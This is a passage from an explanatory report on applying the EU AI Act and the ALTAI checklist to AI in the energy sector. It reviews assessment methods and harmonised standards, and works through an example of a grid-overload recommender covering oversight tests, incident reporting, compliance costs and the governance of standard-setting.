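| Accountability | Distrust of how the system was developed | A written record of trade-offs, for example between accuracy and explainability |

In each round of development, the team fills in ALTAI, identifies the most important risks, picks methods from the tables and plans specific actions. The researchers recommend at least one full-time developer, an energy expert to supervise, and occasional help from a specialist in trustworthy AI. A large grid operator can afford this staffing, but it is a lot for a start-up with four employees.

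The energy examples make abstract questions, such as how fairness applies to a grid, easier to answer. Pelekis and colleagues give the example of programmes that pay customers to shift when they use electricity. If people need a smart meter to take part, those who cannot afford one miss the payments, and their homes may also be missing from the data used to train the next model.

The methods need as much judgement as the questions, though. Longer intervals between readings protect residents' privacy, but they can hide the problem a tool should detect. Suppose a transformer with a limit of 500 kW carries 600 kW for ten minutes and 300 kW for the next twenty. The half-hour average is 400 kW, so the data don't show the overload. To detect overloads, it would be better to measure frequently at the transformer, where the load of many homes is already combined, and less often in each home.

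In nine pilots of the EU project I-NERGY, teams applied E-TAI to 15 use cases and developed 19 services for networks, local energy resources and energy efficiency. This shows that energy companies can use the method. Pelekis and colleagues call the services successful, but they don't compare them with services developed without E-TAI or report how many risks the teams found or fixed.

E-TAI also needs a legal update. It is based on the draft AI Act and tells users to treat most grid-related AI as high-risk, which the electricity entry in Annex III does not support. A team following this advice may spend money on a conformity assessment for a tool that does not need one. It would be more dangerous to complete E-TAI for a high-risk system and assume that this satisfies the Act.

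### DYNAMO: ALTAI combined with Z-Inspection

DYNAMO is an EU project that helps small and medium-sized infrastructure companies share information about cyberattacks. *AI and Cyber Threat Intelligence Management in the Energy Sector*, by Rajamäki, Tikanmäki and colleagues, proposes a way to assess the AI in such information-sharing systems. The approach combines ALTAI with Z-Inspection, a method in which experts from several fields examine one system in its real setting and look for conflicts between values.

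In principle, ALTAI and Z-Inspection complement each other. ALTAI provides the same broad questions for every system, so the team is less likely to forget a subject. The team can then use Z-Inspection to examine one conflict in depth. For example, when a power company warns others about an attack, a detailed report helps them defend themselves but may also reveal the company's own weaknesses, and the company cannot use a checklist to decide how much detail to share.

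The proposed process has seven steps:

1. Define the scope and objectives.
2. Assemble a team from several disciplines.
3. Choose a structured method.
4. Evaluate the technical aspects.
5. Evaluate the ethical aspects.
6. Involve users and decision-makers.
7. Monitor the system and keep improving it.

The process combines Z-Inspection and ALTAI only loosely. The third step lets the team use either one, and the fifth step uses ALTAI again as a source of ethical principles. The process does not specify what to do if the two methods lead to different conclusions, for example if the team gives itself a high ALTAI score for privacy but the outside experts find a serious conflict over privacy.

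There is no evidence yet that the process works. The paper's abstract reports legal compliance and high user satisfaction, but the paper describes work in progress, leaves demonstration and evaluation for later, and contains no user data or test results. Rajamäki and colleagues also state that the Act classes AI systems in the energy sector as high-risk, although the Commission's draft excludes cybersecurity monitoring of grid networks, which is close to what DYNAMO does.

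### Criticisms of the list

ALTAI answers are subjective. Four assessments of the same recommender produced four different profiles, so a buyer cannot use the scores to compare two suppliers. A strict supplier may well give itself a lower score than a careless one. Tokas and colleagues accept this and recommend using the list to structure discussion rather than to derive a definitive score. They suggest that teams discuss their differences, record the reasons and revise their answers. This answers the criticism well, but it means the chart is the least trustworthy part of the web tool, although it is the most eye-catching.

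ALTAI sets no thresholds for its answers. One question is whether the team monitors and documents the system's accuracy, and a supplier can answer "yes" whether it calculates one average error a year or checks every district every day. Borg and colleagues see some sense in such broad questions, because engineers who argue that a car is safe also have to decide what evidence is sufficient and then defend it. The comparison holds only if someone reads the argument critically, which happens in car safety but not in a confidential self-assessment. A utility can partly make up for this by setting its own thresholds before it starts and asking a colleague from outside the project to check the evidence.

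The platform company in the SINTEF study found the analysis "very little useful" for evaluating its recommender, because the questions seemed aimed at companies that develop their own algorithms. The recommendations had the same problem. One was to secure the system against attacks throughout its life, which a company that buys its algorithms can do only in part. Another was to provide a stop button, which made little sense for a shopping website. The tool also does not show which answers led to which recommendations, so a team cannot easily tell which recommendations matter.

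The best reply is that buyers still learn something from a question they cannot answer. If nobody at a utility knows which winters the training data covers, the utility has a good reason to ask the supplier. But this works only if the team writes down "unknown", and the web tool pushes it to guess. Teams would do better to keep their own record alongside the questionnaire, with the evidence for each answer and the name of whoever will find what is missing.

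Six EU projects have tried to make the list easier to use. AI4Europe's *ALTAI assessment tailoring approach* presents their method, which adds explanations, tools and examples from similar cases so that a company can adapt the questions to its sector. The projects developed it because both large and small firms had trouble applying ALTAI. A shorter list from the EU project AI4EU allows a quick scan of a system and could suit a start-up for which E-TAI is too much work.

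The experts finished ALTAI more than two years before ChatGPT appeared, and the list does not cover some problems with language-model tools. One question concerns the procedure for results with a low confidence score. A forecasting model can produce such a score, but a language-model assistant may give a wrong answer in the same confident tone as a right one. The list also has no questions about invented sources, or about instructions that an attacker has hidden in a document the assistant reads.

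Other questions have become more important since 2020. One is whether the team can tell when a system has changed enough to need a new review. A supplier can now replace the model behind an online assistant overnight, and the utility may notice only when the answers differ. The question about mistaking a system for a human is also more relevant now that assistants write fluent messages.

AIOLIA's *Operational ethics guidelines on use cases related to human behaviour and cognition* (2026) provides some support for the list's continued relevance. Participants in six European use cases worked out 12 ethical principles for their own settings, and these generally matched ALTAI well. But ALTAI's seven requirements are so broad that almost any sensible principle would fit under one of them. The match suggests that these headings are still relevant, but it is little evidence about whether the detailed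 questions are.

Tokas and colleagues conclude in the SINTEF study that ALTAI is most effective for a clearly defined system that matters for safety or other important decisions, and whose assessors have full information. It is least suitable for an opaque product that a company has bought and built into a larger service. ALTAI suits an overload warning that a grid operator develops itself, but it is poorly suited to an assistant that runs on another company's language model unless the operator adds its own questions and the supplier helps to answer them.

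### No official successor so far

As far as is known in early December 2026, the Commission has not published a revised ALTAI, and the list's website still carries the 2020 version. Research projects, rather than the Commission, have produced the improvements that Borg and colleagues proposed in 2021, such as versions for different sectors. Tokas and colleagues were still asking for similar changes in 2026. They also want the tool to let assessors state how confident they are in each answer and to carry that uncertainty through to the results.

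The closest thing to a newer official list is a May 2026 checklist from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS, 2026), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data. The checklist helps those institutions judge how mature their human oversight of automated decision-making is. Like ALTAI, it is a self-assessment, not a formal test of compliance. It covers only human oversight, so a utility could use it to make ALTAI's first section more thorough but would still need ALTAI or something similar for the other six requirements.

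## Turning the duties into a design: standards and a worked example

A team can use ALTAI to find out which questions its tool raises, but engineers also need numbers to test against, and the AI Act contains almost none. Harmonised standards are meant to help, but only one has legal effect so far. For most requirements, a provider therefore has to choose and defend its own tests.

The worked example is a recommender for the control room of a transmission grid. When a power line nears overload, the recommender proposes two kinds of action, switching and redispatch. Switching changes the connections at a substation so that power takes another route. Redispatch means paying one power station to produce less and another to produce more.

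Suppose a line with a limit of 1,000 MW is forecast to carry 1,060 MW at six in the evening, and the operator wants to bring it down to 950 MW. If moving 1 MW of production from plant A to plant B takes 0.4 MW off the line, the operator has to move 110 / 0.4 = 275 MW. At a price difference of €60 per MWh, two hours of redispatch cost €33,000. A switching action might take 130 MW off the line at almost no cost, but leave a town dependent on a single line until the operator reverses the switching.

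### From a legal phrase to a test

Article 14 requires that people can "effectively" oversee a high-risk system. To test this, the provider has to name the harm that oversight should prevent. For the recommender, that harm is an operator carrying out an action that makes the overload worse. The provider can then measure how many harmful recommendations operators reject in the time they have.

The pass threshold depends on how much risk is left over. Suppose the tool makes 1,000 recommendations a year, 2% of them harmful, and an automatic simulation blocks 90% of the harmful ones before anyone sees them. Two a year still reach the operators. If the operators reject a share *c* of these, the number of harmful actions they carry out each year is

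1,000 × 0.02 × (1 − 0.9) × (1 − *c*) = 2 × (1 − *c*)

If the grid operator tolerates one such action every two years, *c* must be at least 75%. The provider might aim for 80% to leave a margin.

It could then plant 50 harmful recommendations in simulator sessions and require operators to reject at least 45. Operators with a true rejection rate of 80% would pass about one time in twenty, so a pass is good evidence that the true rate is above 80%.

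The calculation assumes that operators do equally well on the harmful recommendations that the simulation misses. Those may be the hardest to spot, because a faulty sensor can mislead both the simulation and the operator. The 50 planted recommendations should therefore be ones the simulation would miss.

The tolerance of one harmful action every two years is a decision about how much risk is acceptable, and neither the Act nor any measurement sets it. The provider should record who made that decision and why.

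### The state of the European standards

JTC 21, a joint committee of the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC, writes the standards for high-risk systems. The table takes its list from *AI Act and Standardization* (2026) on Luxembourg's standards portal, Portail Qualité, and its consultation dates from Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* (2026) and the German standards body DIN. Deadlines can differ between countries.

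| Subject | Standard | Article | Latest known stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality management | EN 18286 | 17 | In force as a harmonised standard since 14 October 2026 |
| Risk management | prEN 18228 | 9 | Consultation until 30 July 2026 |
| Data quality and governance | prEN 18284 | 10 | With the Commission in July; consultation expected in September |
| Bias | prEN 18283 | 10 | With the Commission in July; consultation expected in September |
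| Logging | prEN 18229-1 | 12 | Consultation until 20 August 2026 |
| Transparency | prEN 18229-2 | 13 | In development |
| Human oversight | prEN 18229-3 | 14 | Consultation until 7 October 2026 |
| Cybersecurity | prEN 18282 | 15 | Consultation until 30 July 2026 |
| Accuracy and robustness | No general draft on the July list | 15 | Unclear |

The prefix "pr" marks a draft standard. As far as is known, only the quality management standard had taken effect by early December.

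It is unclear which draft standard now covers accuracy, and this matters for forecasting tools. In November 2025, Portail Qualité still listed prEN 18229-2 as a draft on accuracy and robustness, while part 1 covered logging, transparency and oversight together. Each of those three subjects now has its own part, but the July list of major drafts includes no general draft on accuracy to replace prEN 18229-2. The list includes a draft on evaluating computer vision, but that doesn't help with load forecasting.

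CEN and CENELEC published the quality-management standard EN 18286 in July 2026, but it had no legal effect until the Commission cited it in the Official Journal that October (Digital Policy Alert). It covers how a provider organises its work, including governance, documentation and control over a system's life cycle. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) links it especially to Article 17, which requires providers of high-risk systems to have a quality management system. A vendor that follows the standard can therefore presume that it complies with Article 17, but it cannot presume that its overload warnings work.

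Standards bodies normally hold a public consultation and then a formal vote. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes an exceptional rule that speeds this up by letting them skip the vote if the consultation goes well. They then leave the comments for the next version, so a first edition may contain mistakes that someone has already pointed out. The quality-management standard did go through a formal vote, according to Danish Standards.

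The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that once a standard is published, the Commission still reviews its substance before citing it. A vendor that designs around a draft should therefore record which version it used and compare it with the final text.

Until then, providers can draw on other documents, though these give no presumption of conformity. Published international standards cover data quality and the explainability of models. DNV has also published a recommended practice on the assurance of AI in industrial systems. In *AI brings huge opportunities and new but manageable risks*, DNV describes the practice as the first of its kind, but it sells assurance services and so has an interest in that description.

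### What the drafts on oversight and data cover

The oversight draft is on sale from €105.20, but its contents list is public in DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026). The headings show the subjects, though not the thresholds. They include:

- the time people have to react, and what to do when real-time intervention is technically infeasible
- overload of the overseer, and conflicts
- review after the event, intervention after an alert, and continuous monitoring
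- limits on the risk that a provider may leave to measures carried out by the deployer
- awareness of automation bias and, separately, testing for it
- functions to disregard, override and reverse an output, and to reach a safe state.

Some of these go into more detail than Article 14, which does not mention testing for automation bias. A provider could prepare for such tests by running simulator sessions with planted errors. The clause on infeasible intervention is relevant to an operator who has only 20 seconds to accept an action. If the final text allows other safeguards in that situation, a provider would no longer need to present a hurried approval as human oversight.

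According to the project description in DIN's *Artificial Intelligence*, the data draft defines metrics and methods for assessing whether data are representative, relevant, complete and correct. *CEN–CENELEC JTC21 and the EU AI Act Article 10 (Data)* (Davenport, 2025), a June 2025 presentation by the convenor of the responsible working group, lists the chapters of an earlier version. They follow a data set from planning through collection and labelling to release, maintenance and retirement. The draft also deals with poisoned data, which is data that someone has deliberately corrupted.

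One chapter covers the "semantic independence" of testing data. On a grid, one storm can produce thousands of readings. If half of them go into the training set and half into the test set, no reading appears in both, but the model is still tested on a storm it was trained on. A vendor can avoid this by putting all readings from one disturbance into the same set.

The committee left out the rules on using sensitive personal data to correct bias, partly because it did not know how to standardise phrases such as "strictly necessary". Article 4a has since replaced those rules but uses similar wording, so the difficulty remains. Davenport also asked for help with measures of bias.

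### One recommender, two intended purposes

The vendor in this example can sell the same software with either of two statements of intended purpose.

- **Advisory version:** "Suggests switching and redispatch plans for congestion expected 2 to 24 hours ahead. Separate software detects overloads, and operators check each plan in their own simulator."
- **Relied-on version:** "Warns of overloads up to 60 minutes ahead and proposes actions that prevent them. Lines may carry up to 95% of their limit, instead of 80%, while the tool is running."

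If the advisory version fails, operators lose a convenient source of plans but keep their own warnings and simulator, and a 20% margin on every line. Protection relays alone would not make a failure harmless, because they cannot rule out a cascade.

If the relied-on version misses an overload, most of that margin is already gone. The provider intends this version to prevent danger, and its failure could cause danger, so it is a safety component under either test.

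| | Advisory version | Relied-on version |
|---|---|---|
| Likely class | Not high-risk | High-risk when a critical entity uses it |
| Articles 8 to 15 | Voluntary | Mandatory from 2 December 2027 |
| Before marketing | No conformity assessment | Technical documentation, self-assessment, declaration of conformity and CE mark |
| Grid operator's duties | AI literacy | Also competent overseers, logs, monitoring and incident reports |

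The advisory label holds only while it matches how the control room uses the tool. If the grid operator buys that version and then raises its line limits because the tool seems reliable, the operator gives the tool a high-risk purpose and takes over the provider's duties under Article 25.

The vendor may foresee this. If operators regularly ask for plans ten minutes before an overload, they are using a planning tool to manage emergencies. The vendor could block requests made less than two hours before an expected overload, or accept that it is selling a live tool and classify it accordingly.

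### From article to evidence

The next table turns the Act's requirements into tests for the relied-on version. **All numbers are illustrative** and don't come from the Act or any standard. A real provider would derive its own from its risk assessment.

| Article | Requirement | Design feature | Test | Pass threshold | Evidence on file |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Data cover the conditions of use | Simulated cases fill gaps in the records | Count the test cases for each single-line outage at five levels of demand | At least 30 for each combination | Coverage table that marks simulated cases |
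| 10 | Test data are independent | Readings from one disturbance stay in one set | Search both sets for the same disturbance | No matches | Lineage record and search results |
| 10 | Faulty readings do not enter the data unnoticed | Comparison of power entering and leaving each substation | Plant 500 faults of different kinds | 95% found; under 1% of good readings flagged | Results for each kind of fault |
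| 12 | Engineers can reconstruct events | Log of inputs, model version, screen and operator's choice | An outside engineer reconstructs 20 recommendations | All 20 | The engineer's report |
| 13 | Operators can interpret forecasts | Unit, time and range next to each value | 20 operators answer ten questions each about real screens | 190 of 200 answers correct | Answers and screen version |
| 13 | Operators can see the reason for an action | Simulated line loading with and without it | Recalculate 500 actions in the grid operator's own simulator | 495 agree within 2 percentage points | Both sets of results |
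| 14 | Operators reject harmful advice | Alternatives side by side; equally quick accept and reject buttons | Mix 50 harmful recommendations with 500 good ones | At least 45 harmful and at most 25 good ones rejected | Session recordings |
| 14 | Operators can stop a plan safely | A stop button that finishes or reverses the current step | Stop 200 plans at every step | No line above its limit afterwards | Simulator logs |
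| 15 | Warnings arrive in time | A second, simpler calculation running in parallel | Simulate 3,000 overloads | At most 20 missed or less than 15 minutes ahead | Results and list of misses |

If the tool misses no more than 20 of the 3,000 overloads, the provider can state with 95% confidence that its miss rate is below 1% in the simulated conditions. At a miss rate of 1%, the expected number of misses would be 30, and a result of 20 or fewer would occur less than one time in twenty.

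Meeting one threshold can make another harder to meet. A more sensitive tool misses fewer warnings, but it also gives operators more false alarms, and they may start to ignore its alerts. The provider could limit false alarms to, say, two per shift and require the tool to meet both this limit and the one on missed warnings with the same settings.

The table also needs a rule for failures. If operators reject only 41 of the 50 harmful recommendations, the team should keep the original threshold rather than lower it to 40. It can change the screen, improve the training or block more bad plans automatically, and then repeat the test with new examples, because the operators have already seen the old ones. Keeping the failed result on file lets the team show an authority why the design changed.

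The tests can expose design faults that a written review might miss. If several operators mistake a load percentage for a probability, the vendor could show the load in megawatts instead. This change is easy to make before the first sale but much harder once several control rooms have trained their staff on the old screen.

Changing an existing control room may be the hardest part. According to DNV, a grid operator typically takes up to ten years to introduce a new system for monitoring and controlling its equipment. A vendor whose design depends on new buttons in the main control screen should therefore check early whether the grid operator can add them. If it can't, control-room staff may have to read recommendations on a separate screen, and the vendor has to run the oversight tests with that setup.

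### The tool in operation

Suppose the tool passes and goes into service. For each recommendation, it logs the measurements it used, the model version, the alternatives shown on the screen, the operator's choice and the line loadings afterwards. Without a record of the alternatives, an investigator could see that the operator accepted Plan A but not that the screen had left out a safer Plan B.

**Drift.** Eight months later, a new 400 MW wind farm joins the grid. The share of hours with conditions outside the tested range rises from 2% to 9%, above an alarm level of 5% (again illustrative). Retraining will take six weeks, and until then the operators will see the warning about unfamiliar conditions so often that they may stop reading it. The grid operator therefore goes back to the 80% line limit, which restores the margin but makes redispatch more expensive in the meantime.

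The vendor had planned for retraining in its original conformity assessment, but the new model still has to pass the tests in the table. A lower average error is not enough, because the new model may be better on windy days but worse when a line is out of service.

The following winter, a faulty sensor shows a line as connected when it is not. The tool recommends a switching action that relies on this line to carry 130 MW. The operator accepts, the power flows through a third line instead, and the protection system disconnects that line. About 20,000 homes lose power for 40 minutes. The automatic simulation had approved the plan because it used the same faulty reading.

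If this is a serious incident, Article 73 gives the vendor up to 15 days to report it to the national authority, 10 if someone has died, and two for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. The power came back after 40 minutes, so it is debatable whether the outage was "irreversible". The vendor would be wise to send a short initial report within two days and complete it later.

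The provider should also not repair the model immediately. Under Article 73, it must inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. The grid operator can switch the tool off and return to the lower line limit while engineers preserve a copy of the model, the logs and the sensor readings.

**Redesign.** The logs show that the line reported as connected had carried 0 MW for three hours. The vendor adds a check that compares each line's reported status with its measured flow, and adds frozen status readings to the faults it plants in tests. It then has to decide whether these changes are a substantial modification, which would require a new conformity assessment. Adding a button that lets the tool carry out its own recommendations would be a bigger change, because it would alter the tool's intended purpose.

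### What the supplier and the grid operator must hand over

Article 25 is mainly about how information reaches whoever has the provider's duties. It covers two situations that are relevant to the recommender.

The vendor may build the tool from parts that other companies supply, such as a weather forecast. Article 25 requires the provider of a high-risk system and the supplier of such a part to agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help the provider needs. If the weather company replaces its model, the recommender may become less accurate even though the vendor has changed nothing. The agreement should therefore require the weather company to give the vendor advance notice and time to test the new forecasts. Free and open-source components are largely exempt from this requirement, so a vendor that uses them has to do more of the checking itself.

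Alternatively, the grid operator may take over the provider's duties and need the vendor's help to meet them. For instance, before raising its line limits, the operator would need to know that the tool has never been tested less than two hours before an overload.

When the vendor remains the provider, the grid operator's duties to pass on information come mainly from Article 26 on deployers. The contract has to fill in the rest. A workable exchange could look like this:

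| When | Vendor to grid operator | Grid operator to vendor |
|---|---|---|
| Before purchase | Test results by condition, known failures and data coverage | Network layout, operating rules and planned use |
| Before the start | Instructions, training material and simulator cases | Names of overseers and results of local tests |
| In operation | Notice of updates, and new test results | Drift figures, rejected recommendations and sensor faults |
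| After an incident | Analysis of the cause, and a corrected version | Immediate notice, preserved logs and the operators' account |

Article 25 preserves the vendor's intellectual property and trade secrets, and the grid operator has reason to keep detailed network maps secret because they could help someone plan an attack. The operator could run the tests itself and share only the results, although the vendor may then find it harder to locate the cause of a failure.

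### What compliance may cost

The best-known cost estimates come from the Commission's 2021 impact assessment, which accompanied the first draft of the Act. For an average high-risk system costing €170,000, it estimated that meeting the requirements would cost €6,000 to €7,000 and verification another €3,000 to €7,500. It estimated the cost of users' time spent on human oversight at €5,000 to €8,000 a year.

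A supporting study led by the think tank CEPS estimated that compliance would cost about €29,000 per system, or 17% of the price, for a company with none of the required measures in place. It put the cost of a new quality management system at between €193,000 and €330,000, plus about €71,000 a year for maintenance. A company that already has such a system only needs to extend it, and one that sells ten products can spread the cost across them, but a start-up with a single product has neither advantage.

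These figures predate the final law and the standards, and they are averages across sectors, so they are a poor guide to the price of a grid tool. The cost of oversight, for example, depends on staffing. If the operator who reviews the recommendations is already on shift, the extra cost may be small. Adding a second operator around the clock means covering 8,760 hours a year, or five to six full-time jobs at 1,600 hours each. At €80,000 per job, that is more than €400,000 a year.

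Testing can take little operator time. At two minutes each, the 550 recommendations in the oversight test take just over 18 hours in total, or less than two hours for each of ten operators. Preparing realistic cases will take longer, but the vendor can reuse them for training if it reserves some for later tests.

### Help for smaller firms

A regulatory sandbox lets a company develop and test an AI system with guidance from an authority. Participants remain liable for damage, but they face no fines under the Act if they follow the agreed plan and the authority's guidance in good faith. Small and medium-sized firms get priority access, which is generally free.

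According to the European Parliamentary Research Service, each member state should have at least one sandbox running by 2 August 2027, four months before the duties for Annex III systems begin. A vendor that enters a sandbox on that date will hardly have time to test the tool's recommendations over a winter and then redesign it. It should look for a country that opens its sandbox earlier, or start testing with a utility.

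The EU also co-funds test facilities where companies can try out AI products in realistic conditions. One of them, Citcom.ai, serves cities and covers energy among other subjects, and a research project called AI-EFFECT is developing a facility specifically for the energy sector. A vendor without access to a control room could use such a facility to find technical faults, but would still need real operators to test oversight.

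Small and medium-sized firms can submit their technical documentation in a simplified form. The 2026 amendment extended this to small mid-caps, which are companies that have outgrown the medium-sized category. The European Parliament and Council of the European Union explain in a recital that these companies face similar administrative burdens and would otherwise have to meet the full rules as soon as they outgrew that category. The shorter form saves writing time, but the tool still has to pass the same tests because a missed overload is just as dangerous when a small company wrote the software.

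### Who decides what the standards require

Even if the recommender conforms to every standard once they are all in force, one objection to calling it trustworthy is that standards bodies will have settled questions of value that a legislature should decide. *Standardised bias?* argues that the Act outsources many of its difficult normative questions to these bodies, including how to assess and reduce bias.

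The recommender raises such a question. Suppose it can relieve a line in two ways. Plan A exposes 5,000 rural homes to a 1% risk of an outage, and Plan B exposes 40,000 city homes to a 0.2% risk. The expected number of homes without power is 50 under Plan A and 80 under Plan B, so a tool that minimises this number always chooses Plan A. If the same problem occurs on 100 evenings, each rural home can expect one outage and the city homes none, and better data cannot settle whether that is fair.

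The campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory made a related complaint to the European Ombudsman, arguing that a few large companies dominate AI standard-setting and that the public cannot find out whom the experts work for. When the group asked for the experts' affiliations, the Commission replied that it had no documents showing them.

In its reply to the Ombudsman, the European Commission described its controls. Seven of its officials follow the committee's work as observers, and about a dozen reviewed all the drafts in February 2025. The Commission can refuse to cite a standard that falls short of the Act, and Parliament or a member state can object after the Commission cites one. But the Commission also said it may not interfere with a standard's technical content if the standard meets the legal requirements.

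The European Ombudsman closed the case on 25 November 2026. It found no maladministration and accepted that the Commission's review is meaningful, but suggested ways to encourage more transparency at the standards bodies (*How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability*, 2026).

That decision clears the Commission's conduct, but the objection still partly holds. Where the Act allows several answers, the committee chooses between them, and the Commission has little reason to intervene. StandICT.eu's *prEN 18283 AI Concepts, measures and requirements for managing bias* summarises the bias draft's scope as including bias that the provider and deployer do not want "according to their specification". If neither objects to rural homes bearing most of the outages, that part of the standard may not help those homes.

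The best defence of standards is that somebody has to turn "sufficiently representative" into a procedure, and Parliament cannot do this for every industry. Standards are also voluntary, although a small vendor will rarely defend its own method when following a standard offers a presumption of conformity. Standards could sensibly prescribe how to measure an effect, while a public body decides how much of it is acceptable. For outages, the obvious body is the energy regulator, and the provider should record the regulator's decision as an input to the design.

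### Paperwork and performance

The other main objection is that providers will produce documents instead of better systems. This has some force, because the first standard to take effect concerns the organisation rather than the product. A provider could have excellent procedures for approving a new model and still approve a bad one. Providers also assess their own compliance for most Annex III uses, so a tool might go on sale without anyone outside the company checking its tests.

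Still, documentation makes some failures harder to hide. After the faulty-sensor incident, the logs and test records would show whether the vendor had ever tested for frozen status readings. Without them, the vendor could blame the sensor or the operator, and nobody could disprove it. Besides documentation, the Act requires testing and an appropriate level of accuracy.

A tool can still pass every test in the table and fail in service if the vendor trained and tested it with the same faulty simulator. Conformity is therefore good evidence that a particular version passed particular tests, but weaker evidence of how it will perform in conditions nobody thought to test. Conversely, an older tool that has worked well for ten years may lack the records to show conformity, even though operators have better grounds to trust it than a new product with complete records.

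A grid operator can gather its own evidence before it relies on the recommender. It could run the tool for a winter without showing the recommendations to its operators, then simulate the effect each recommendation would have had. After that it could introduce the advisory version and, if the results are still good, raise the limit on a few lines from 80% to 85% before going further. It should also ask the vendor for the tests the tool failed, because a record of passes alone shows little about where the tool fails.
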